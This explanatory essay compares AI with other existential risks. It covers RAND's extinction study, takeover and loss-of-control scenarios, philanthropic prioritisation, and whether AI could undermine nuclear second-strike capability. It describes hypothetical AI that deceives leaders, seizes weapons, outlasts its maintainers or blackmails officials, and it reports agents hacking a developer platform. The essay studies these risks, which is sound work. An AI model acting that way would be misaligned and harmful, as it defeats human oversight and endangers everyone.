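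Much of AI's effect on other dangers would come through tension of this kind. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces several such effects without assuming that AI will ever match human intelligence. For example, the mere belief that America and China are in an AI race could discourage cooperation, weaken safety precautions and take money from work on other dangers. The paper describes how these effects could arise but doesn't estimate their size, and it deliberately says little about AI's benefits, so it can't show whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

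Ord's reasoning suggests looking first at how AI affects the largest risks, because that is where a risk factor adds the most danger. On his figures, if AI made an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics 50% more likely, it would add about 1.7 percentage points to total existential risk. If it tripled the figure for nuclear war, it would add 0.2 points. So AI's effect on biology probably matters more for existential risk than its effect on nuclear crises. This may not hold for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, where forecasters rate nuclear war much higher.

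Ord also thinks the idea of a security factor is dangerous, because people can describe almost any good cause as one. He worries that those who now work on neglected dangers will drift towards causes that everyone already supports. Something similar could happen with AI, which affects so many problems that nearly any AI policy might count as reducing existential risk.

### The RAND study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Vermeer's group at RAND, avoids putting a percentage on the risk because the group doubted that such forecasts were much use for policy. Their hypothesis, as Vermeer put it in Scientific American, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate), not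 whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors as extinction.

For nuclear weapons, the team considered three ways AI could bring about their use. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false data, or it might take over the weapons through their computer systems. The team found that none of these would lead to extinction, because the weapons are not destructive enough. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

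The result for pathogens was less definite. A combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100% lethality, but the AI would have to hunt down the isolated survivors while the people running its power stations and data centres were dying. According to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out.

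Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide would not warm the planet enough to cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases would leave nowhere to live, and the amount needed is less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year. The team called this a true extinction threat, but could not see how AI would be instrumental in it.

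By any of these routes, the AI would need all four things Vermeer named: the aim of causing human extinction, control of the physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without them. The team thought it plausible that someone could build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally.

Some of these findings will last longer than others. A cleverer attacker would not change the number of warheads or the strength of greenhouse gases, but whether an AI could outlast its maintainers depends on how good robots are, and that is changing. The team mostly assessed one weapon at a time, though they recognised that combining weapons would make extinction easier. A pathogen would not have to kill 99% of people if nuclear strikes then hit the surviving population centres, and the few people left might not survive the next natural disaster. The word "conclusively"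 also sets a high bar, so the hypothesis could survive simply because nobody knew enough to settle the case of the pathogens.

The study's choice of routes matters most in judging whether AI risk is separate, because all three routes were already on the list of global catastrophes. The study therefore could not have found an AI catastrophe that wasn't also a nuclear, biological or climatic one.

### Routes that nobody has listed

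The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation in Amsterdam, argued in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an advanced AI would have no reason to keep to the three routes RAND considered, and that RAND's team had tried to predict the moves of something vastly smarter than themselves. The history of weapons lends this some support. poppinfresh observes that a researcher in the 1930s could look back in horror at mustard gas and machine guns without foreseeing the atomic bomb, which was about ten years away.

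One reader asked the Observatory for a concrete example of another route. The reply described what an AI could do once it ruled, such as ordering some people to kill others, but did not describe a new weapon. Without an example, the argument shows that RAND's three findings set no upper limit on the risk, but not that the risk is high. The same argument could be made against a list of thirty routes. Most of RAND's four requirements would also still apply, because even an unknown weapon has to exist in the physical world, and an AI that used it would have to avoid being stopped and then manage without people.

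The objective of causing extinction looks like the weakest requirement. RAND's team said that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right for a campaign to hunt down survivors. But people have driven many species extinct unintentionally by taking over the land they lived on. An AI that controlled the world's industry and gave no weight to human survival might drive humans extinct in the same way.

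*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) suggests a way to make progress on unlisted routes. It divides possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that have happened. Nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of the unimagined ones, because probabilities require distinct events that people can describe. The paper therefore proposes that one group keep writing detailed scenarios while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Each round of scenarios turns some unimagined events into imagined ones. It can also calm people, since some frightening ideas look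 much less likely once somebody writes out every step. RAND's study was in effect one such round, and those who believe in other routes could contribute to the next.

The Observatory has a better argument that doesn't depend on an unknown weapon. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, with some 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that won control this way could take as long as it liked to decide what to do with the survivors.

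The comparison makes a takeover look too easy, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and an AI would first need something to do the work of that army. It also makes the outcome look too mild. The Dutch government carried on the war from London, and Allied armies ended the occupation five years later. If an AI took control everywhere, there would be nowhere to set up a government in exile and no outside army to end the occupation. RAND counted only extinction, so its study would have excluded a takeover that killed one person in 8,000, even though such a takeover could be an existential catastrophe.

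### The part that stands apart

AI misuse does not need its own category in a list of catastrophes. A virus that terrorists design with AI spreads like any other engineered virus, and much the same defences apply. The same is true of a nuclear war that begins over an AI project. In both cases, estimating how much AI changes the probability is more informative than debating how to classify the deaths.

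Loss of control is different, though it is less separate from the other risks than the 4% in the invented example suggests. An AI that had escaped control might well use a pathogen, and vaccines and protective equipment would then help. But most existing defences were not designed for an opponent like this. Nuclear deterrence works on governments that fear retaliation, and public health plans assume a virus that cannot study them and work around them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the same distinction in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They think that a country racing to build superintelligence risks being overtaken by a rival or setting off a war, as in earlier arms races. The new danger is that everyone might lose control of the future to agents far more intelligent than people.

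A loss of control that involves no weapon is the AI risk with the best claim to being separate from the others. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux asks what happens if people hand their ability to make decisions and shape the future over to machines, and how they would know they had begun to lose it. Chin lists this gradual loss of control separately from the sudden kind. It is not a form of pandemic, nuclear war or climate change, and a government that had abolished nuclear weapons and could stop any virus would be no better protected against it.

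## How do prioritisers choose between AI and other catastrophes?

Prioritisers are the people and organisations that rank global problems to direct money, careers or policy. They try to estimate how much each extra dollar or worker would reduce the total risk. Likelihood alone isn't enough to go on, because the most likely catastrophe may be a danger that nobody knows how to reduce, or one that already has so many people working on it that another would make little difference.

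### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Many prioritisers break this quantity into three factors. Scale is the good that would come from solving the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase that one extra dollar represents, which is large when a field has little money. The three multiply together, and the middle terms cancel:

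Prioritisers can compare AI with other catastrophes by estimating how much good an extra dollar would do for each, using the formula (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar.

Prioritisers may choose a problem over a much larger one if it is more neglected. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Alexander Berger why Coefficient Giving, the American funder he runs (formerly Open Philanthropy), did not spend more on American democracy. Berger agreed that the United States mattered enormously, but said that problems elsewhere had much less support from civil society, so there was more left to do.

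For existential risks, scale is the easiest factor to define. All existential catastrophes are about equally bad, so the scale of a danger is roughly the amount it adds to the total risk. Tractability, or how easily people could reduce a risk, is much harder. *A critique of The Precipice*, a post by four writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that Toby Ord spent much of his book estimating probabilities and almost none of it estimating tractability. Ord instead proposed that when people have no idea which danger is more tractable, the world should divide its resources in proportion to each danger's share of the total risk.

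The four writers think we have some idea how much spending on each risk would achieve. Scientists understand pandemics fairly well, and most of the remaining obstacles are in engineering, regulation and politics. Nobody has a comparably precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold or how to make a very capable system safe. The writers would therefore expect a dollar spent on AI to achieve less than AI's share of the risk suggests.

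### A worked example

Suppose each doubling of annual spending on a danger removes a tenth of the risk that remains. If the risk is r when the world spends S, then raising spending to T leaves a risk of

r × 0.9^log₂(T/S).

For a small increase in spending from S to T, the risk falls by about 0.15 × r × (T − S)/S. The return on an extra dollar therefore depends on r/S, the size of the risk relative to current spending on reducing it.

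Suppose also that the world spends $1 billion a year on AI safety and $150 million on preventing engineered pandemics. In 2026, Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit close to the first amount to AI and has already committed close to the second to biosecurity. The figures leave out governments, companies and other donors. The table shows what another $10 million would achieve under three of the earlier sets of estimates.

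| Estimates used | Risk from AI | Risk from engineered pandemics | Fall in risk if the $10 million goes to AI | Fall in risk if it goes to pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 3.3% | 151 in a million | 325 in a million |
| Specialists, 2022 | 3% | 1% | 45 in a million | 98 in a million |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.4% | 0.01% | 6 in a million | 1 in a million |

With Ord's estimates or the specialists', the money does about twice as much good spent on pandemics as on AI, even though both rate AI the greater danger. With the superforecasters' estimates, it does six times as much good spent on AI. The superforecasters are the least worried about AI, but they rate the risk from engineered pandemics so much lower that AI still looks like the better use of money.

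AI comes out ahead when someone thinks the ratio of AI risk to pandemic risk is higher than the ratio of AI spending to pandemic spending. AI gets 6.7 times as much money in this example, so it comes out ahead on the superforecasters' estimate that it is forty times as dangerous, but not on Ord's and the specialists' estimate that it is three times as dangerous. For a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters think the risk from AI is only two and a half times the risk from engineered pandemics, so a donor who relied on them and wanted to prevent that kind of disaster would give to work on pandemics.

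The answer is just as sensitive to the other assumptions. If government spending brought total pandemic spending to $1 billion, AI would rank above pandemics on all three sets of estimates. If each doubling of pandemic spending removed a fifth of the risk instead of a tenth, the sort of difference the four critics have in mind, the return on that spending would roughly double.

Under the doubling assumption, the world does best by following Ord's rule and spending on each danger in proportion to the risk that remains, because an extra dollar then achieves as much against one danger as against another. The four critics object that Ord gave no proof of the rule. It follows here only because the example makes the two dangers equally tractable. On Ord's figures, the world would spend about three dollars on AI for every dollar on engineered pandemics.

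### When the risks are large

Adding up risks works only when they are small. Suppose humanity faces two independent dangers, one with a 10% chance of killing everyone and one with a 90% chance. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, so the total risk is 91%. Removing the 10% danger lowers the total to 90%, a gain of 1 percentage point. Removing the 90% danger lowers it to 10%, a gain of 81 points. The second danger is only nine times as large as the first, but removing it does 81 times as much good, because people saved from the smaller danger would probably be killed by the larger one anyway.

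Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) report in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* that people are bad at dividing resources among threats to survival. They point out that this problem has a different structure from many other decisions.

The effect shrinks as the risks get smaller. In a discussion of the study, Elga compared a danger that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with one it has a 99% chance of surviving. Reducing the larger risk by a small, fixed amount produces a 10% larger gain in overall survival than reducing the smaller risk by the same amount. If the chance of surviving the larger danger were 80%, the gain would be about 24% larger. Elga agreed with a reader that the effect makes very little difference when every risk is close to zero.

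On Ord's figures, the advantage for AI would be about 7%, far too small to cancel the twofold advantage of pandemics in the worked example. But some people believe that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. If that chance were 90%, each percentage point taken off the risk from pandemics would raise humanity's chance of survival by only a tenth of a point. These people therefore have a good reason, which someone with Ord's estimates lacks, to work only on AI.

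Comparing AI with other catastrophes as separate risks assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful because AI could help someone make a pathogen. A safeguard that stops a model from giving such help lowers both AI risk and biological risk, so a prioritiser who counts only one of these benefits will undervalue it.

### What the main prioritisers do

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, but until recently its podcast, articles and job listings covered many others. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (April 2025) announced that 80,000 Hours would concentrate on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with humans at almost all intellectual work. The organisation thought AGI might arrive within a decade, and that people could still influence the laws and norms around it because governments had not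 yet settled them. It also said it had too few researchers and writers to cover AI well and keep producing new work on other problems.

The shortage of staff is a reason for a small organisation to specialise, whatever the relative sizes of the dangers, but it would be a much weaker reason for a government. 80,000 Hours called its decision to specialise a bet that might not pay off, and said that other areas would become more neglected because it would do little or no research on careers in them. It suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. It has kept its old articles online, still covers biological weapons where AI makes them more dangerous, and does not think that everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

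The organisation has since become a little less sure of the timing. Until January 2026 it wrote of "AGI by 2030". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

On neglectedness, 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from AI. A 2025 count found 1,100, but it included only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs between 3,000 and 4,000 people, and the World Health Organization employs more than 8,000. AI safety is therefore small beside conservation or public health as a whole, but these figures are much less useful for comparing it with work on engineered pandemics, since most of the World Health Organization's staff work on other things.

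Coefficient Giving has also moved towards AI, but it still funds a range of causes. Its money comes mostly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Berger explains the approach in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The foundation has traditionally tried to equalise marginal returns by shifting money between causes until an extra dollar would do about the same amount of good in any of them. It also divides some of its budget by worldview, because donors who disagree about the value of, say, farm animals or future generations have no common scale on which to compare a malaria net with a slightly lower chance of extinction.

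Berger came to the foundation to research global health and at first doubted that work on AI was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. He writes that he half expected progress to slow down each year, but it never did. In March 2026 he still thought spending on AI might not rise dramatically that year, because the foundation might focus on building organisations that could use more money later.

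Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to AI safety at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligning AI. Biosecurity received $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 before the announcement. The foundation says it is hurrying mainly because many experts now expect AI to transform the world sooner than they used to, and because a wave of new donations may be coming that organisations could use well only if they had already hired people and made plans.

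Coefficient Giving still funds causes other than AI. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that the foundation committed that sum in July 2026 to GiveWell, which finds highly cost-effective global health charities.

Other funders deliberately spread their money among catastrophes. Longview Philanthropy runs the Emerging Challenges Fund, which pools donations for reducing global catastrophic risks. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that the fund's grantmakers follow changes in the risks and the available funding so they can fill gaps within days. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, runs the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which is much smaller than Coefficient Giving. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totalling just over $1 million. Most of the money paid for better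 testing of AI models, but about $400,000 went to two organisations that work on both AI policy and biosecurity.

Nuclear risk gets far less from foundations. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, uses data from the Peace and Security Funding Map to put the total at $83.7 million in 2018 and $27.2 million in 2021. The 2021 figure is five years old, but Coefficient Giving committed almost thirteen times as much to AI in August 2026 alone. Foundations' spending is a poor measure of total effort because governments pay for most work on arms control, safeguards and warhead security. If total spending on reducing nuclear risk were $4 billion a year, the fall in foundation funding between 2018 and 2021 would have reduced it by little more than 1%.

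### Concentrating on AI or keeping a portfolio

The best argument for concentrating on AI is that it may be both the largest risk and the most urgent one. Some work on AI will be useless if it comes after the systems it was meant to make safe, whereas work on nuclear arsenals will probably still be useful in twenty years. Specialists also learn things that generalists don't, so an adviser who knows every AI safety team may place people better than one who knows a little about six fields.

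*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a benevolent planner who weighs the benefits of AI-driven growth against the chance that AI takes over and humans die out. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction even when it is unlikely, and may prefer not to build such AI at all if the risk cannot be eliminated. That preference can reverse if the benefits of ever greater wealth have no upper limit, but the planner would still pay a lot for safety. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world badly underinvests in AI safety. However, their model compares AI safety with growth, not with other ways of preventing catastrophes, such as vaccines or arms control. Much the same reasoning would support spending more on any danger that might kill everyone, so it supports a larger total budget but doesn't show how to divide it.

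The argument for spreading money across a portfolio of causes starts from diminishing returns. The first $10 million spent in a field usually goes to its best projects, and later money goes to weaker ones. As money moves into AI, the remaining opportunities there get worse while those in neglected fields stay good. In the worked example, which uses Ord's figures and holds pandemic spending at $150 million, the two causes would offer equal returns if the world spent about $450 million on AI. If AI spending rose above that, a donor who used Ord's estimates should prefer pandemics, despite thinking AI three times as dangerous.

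Although the estimates are very uncertain, as people often point out, that isn't always a reason to spread money across causes. Investors diversify because they will accept a lower average return for a smaller chance of losing everything, but a donor who wants to minimise the total risk doesn't have that reason. Someone unsure whether to trust Ord or the superforecasters could average the two, which gives 5.2% for AI and 1.7% for engineered pandemics. In the worked example, that donor would still give the next $10 million to pandemics, because Ord's estimates are much larger and so largely determine the average. More generally, uncertainty tends to favour whichever cause would be the best use of money if the danger is great.

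The four critics of *The Precipice* make a different case for diversification. They think probabilities for unprecedented events are so unreliable that people should put more money into resilience, such as supplies of food, water and medicine, and the knowledge survivors would need to rebuild. Such preparations help in a nuclear winter, a plague or a disaster nobody has imagined. The critics admit the approach is brutal, since it plans for many people to die. It also seems least useful against AI, because a stockpile that feeds a town through a famine may not protect it from a hostile AI system that would take its land.

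Much of this dispute goes away once it's clear whose budget is under discussion. Ord's rule describes how the whole world should divide its resources, and he says that each donor should push the world towards that division. A single organisation can therefore work on only one risk, as 80,000 Hours does with AI, without believing that everyone should. The same applies to a foundation that gives only to nuclear security. The risk is that many organisations read the same arguments and move in the same direction at once, each assuming that others will cover what it has left. A large funder such as Coefficient Giving can't rely on that assumption, because it provides much of the remaining money in some fields.

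### Does concern about AI crowd out other dangers?

Critics of the extinction debate complain that it takes attention from problems that are already hurting people. They usually mean AI's current harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument from newspapers and blogs. According to the critics, talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and leads politicians to write laws for imaginary future systems instead of present ones.

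Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction had these effects. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. They think ChatGPT explains both the alarm and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. They also point out that extra money could go towards both present and future problems. Their reply shows that the critics have not proved their case, but it doesn't rule out that some distraction has happened.

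Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. Two experiments included only Americans, and the third included Americans and Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

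The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Every group in that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

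This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites it to support the broader claim that one worry about AI tends to strengthen others. But someone rating problems can give every one nine out of ten, while a minister with little time or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The published results also don't cover nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other societal issues, but their article discusses only AI's own risks and benefits.

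Philanthropic funding for nuclear security fell by two thirds between 2018 and 2021, before the boom in AI, so concern about AI can't explain most of the decline. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the field's largest donors, had funded work on global security since 1984. According to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, it announced in early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared, that it would leave the field after a final round of grants ending in 2023. It made the decision after a scheduled review of the programme.

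*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated that MacArthur's departure from nuclear security funding would leave a shortfall of about $5 million a year, even after counting new donors such as Longview. That is about 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. A few donors could easily close the gap, so their priorities might explain why they have not done so better than a lack of money would, though nobody seems to have tested this.

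Contrary to the distraction argument, Coefficient Giving's commitments to biosecurity have grown at least fivefold since 2024, almost as fast as its commitments to AI. When it invited proposals for biosecurity projects in 2026, one reason it gave was that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop. Concern about AI seems to have brought biosecurity money that might otherwise have gone to something unrelated.

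Competition for people may be more serious than competition for money. Coefficient Giving says that a shortage of staff time, not money, is the main limit on its growth, and it wants many more people to work on AI safety and biosecurity. Money may soon be even less scarce. Smith reports an estimate that planned share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets, enough for donations of about $40 billion a year. But a biologist or arms-control lawyer can take only one job at a time. 80,000 Hours' decision to stop researching most careers outside AI is therefore the clearest case of AI drawing effort from other dangers, a result the organisation expected.

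On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares describe superintelligence as a third threat alongside nuclear war and bioterrorism, and one they consider more urgent. They ask readers to imagine nuclear power plants that become more profitable the more they enrich their uranium, until at some unknown level the fuel ignites the atmosphere. Half a dozen companies are enriching it as fast as they can. If the comparison is right, it would be sensible to move people from work on other dangers to AI. But their argument depends on their belief that a child born in America today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school, and few of the forecasters surveyed so far would agree.

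### If the case for AI risk is weak

Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority of our time. Many defend this view by pointing to existential risks, of which they consider AI the largest. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that if the case for AI risk is weak, the case for putting existential risks ahead of poverty, global health and climate change is weaker too.

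Thorstad disputes the argument that advanced AI will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He accepts that power is useful, but denies that an AI would therefore pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI with even moderately decent values might show similar restraint. He thinks neither informal arguments about badly specified goals nor mathematical theorems about power-seeking show otherwise. As an illustration, he told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused.

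A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a system will act when it has a task to finish. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, over several days. The hack was very far from disempowering humanity, and Thorstad could fairly say that his argument concerns only the extreme case. He has found a gap in one leading argument for AI takeover, which is a reason to lower an estimate that rested on it, but not to zero. The gap does not affect the risk that people will misuse AI.

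If AI posed no existential risk, Ord's other estimates would still imply about a 9% chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, slightly more than half his original total. Engineered pandemics account for more than a third of that 9%. A donor who accepted those figures would have good reason to move money from AI to biosecurity, but one who had come to distrust the method of estimating such risks would be more likely to give it to malaria nets. Biosecurity might then lose some of the funding that concern about AI helped to attract.

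## Could AI decide which states hold military power?

Even if humans keep control of AI, a government with a large lead in AI might no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) credit that fear with keeping the United States and the Soviet Union from total war. A state without that fear might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states.

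### What nuclear weapons protect

James Fearon, a political scientist, explains in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) why nuclear weapons help poor countries more than rich ones. A country once had to defend itself with an army, whose size depended on the country's population and wealth. A nuclear missile can destroy a city without an army winning a battle first. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy, but it is fairly safe from invasion because it could destroy some of an invader's cities, and America's thousands of extra warheads don't change that.

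Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more, and Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than anyone else cares about removing him.

This protection covers little beyond a state's most important interests. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that nuclear weapons do not end coercion, competition or even the risk of war. But they do limit what Washington can demand of Russia, even though the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war over something it cares about enough.

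Even enormous wealth from AI would not remove those limits. To escape them, the leading country would have to take away its rival's second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways it could try: destroying the weapons before the rival fires them, cutting off the orders to fire, or shooting the missiles down.

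### Finding and destroying the weapons

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it, arriving distorted and mixed with ship noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles.

AI might help find submarines by combining many faint signals. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and its movement can leave a wake on the surface that satellite radar may detect. Software could compare these traces with sonar recordings and intercepted messages, and underwater drones could then follow whatever it found. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, adds that satellites measuring depth with pulses of light might find even a stationary submarine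 down to about 200 metres in clear weather.

Detecting submarines in even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and today's drones have little endurance and cannot communicate secretly over long distances. Some of the sensors would have to sit in waters that the rival patrols, and the rival could jam them or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests fleets of drones that imitate a submarine's signature, so AI could also help the side hiding its submarines. Fearon relays a colleague's simpler idea of keeping missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow them.

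Mobile launchers, the missile-carrying trucks that Russia and China use, look more vulnerable. They hide under netting and bridges and move at night or under cloud. But the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and software could learn to recognise the launchers from the many pictures of them being paraded through Beijing. The software would only have to narrow down where each truck might be, because in most published models the attacker bombards that whole area, and a smaller area takes fewer warheads. The defender can respond cheaply with decoys, netting over roads or faster driving, and in a crisis it could shoot down satellites to open gaps in coverage.

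The attacker also has to find all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once. Suppose it has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers. Its chance of destroying all 110 is 0.99¹¹⁰, or about one in three. To raise that to 90%, it would need a 99.9% chance against each. A single surviving submarine might carry 200 warheads. In reality the chances would be linked, since one flaw in the satellite network could hide many targets. No one could discover that flaw by rehearsing the attack.

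### Disabling command and control

An attacker that could not find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire from reaching them. America's nuclear command network contains more than 150 systems, including early-warning satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. AI could help an attacker locate mobile or airborne command posts. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the more plausible threat, and the hardest to assess, because governments keep these networks' weaknesses secret. Pimpale notes that Anthropic's Mythos model has shown how well AI can find software vulnerabilities. He doubts that anyone could hack a launch system outright, but thinks an attacker might confuse or delay the people who have to respond.

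Delay would help an attacker only if the attacker used the time to destroy the weapons. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. Governments can keep critical computers off any outside network and send orders on several frequencies, with codes printed on paper. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. An attacker would have to defeat all of these measures with malware tested only on a model of the real network.

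The people in the chain of command could be another weak point. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail them, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be far from the world's worst problem. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post on AI and nuclear deterrence, predicts that leaders with trustworthy AI advisers of their own could resist such persuasion.

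### Intercepting the missiles

Missile defences have less than half an hour to detect a launch, track warheads moving at about twenty times the speed of sound and hit them. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with about a 55% chance of success. Four interceptors fired at a single missile would stop it about 96% of the time. If 44 missiles were launched, there would be only one interceptor for each, and about 20 missiles would get through, even without decoys.

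AI could predict missile trajectories faster, help design lighter interceptors and perhaps tell warheads from decoys. To tell them apart, it would have to learn from data on a rival's missiles, which the rival could spoil by disguising its tests. Decoys are also much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

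Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a state could smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way.

### The case for a disarming strike by the mid-2030s

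Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks deterrence has lasted because a disarming strike, though physically possible, is too expensive. Orbital interceptors and satellites that track submarines are known ideas, and AI might make them cheap. A star tracker, the device that measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and testing. Pimpale thinks that automating such work with AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots.

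His attacker, which could only be the United States or China, strikes without warning in peacetime, when the rival's bombers are on their airfields, its mobile launchers are in their garrisons, and only a few of its submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from close to the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the rival's leaders would need at least fifteen to understand the warning and order a response. About 100,000 interceptors in orbit would shoot down missiles launched by any surviving forces. Very accurate missiles could carry small warheads, cutting the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which some leaders might find acceptable. He estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could do all this in two to five years.

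Pimpale's own figures suggest the savings would be harder to achieve than this implies. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examined, research and administration made up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI made both free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require hardware production costs to drop by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale expects some saving there, because engineers and inspectors do part of the work, but metal, fuel and launches will still cost money.

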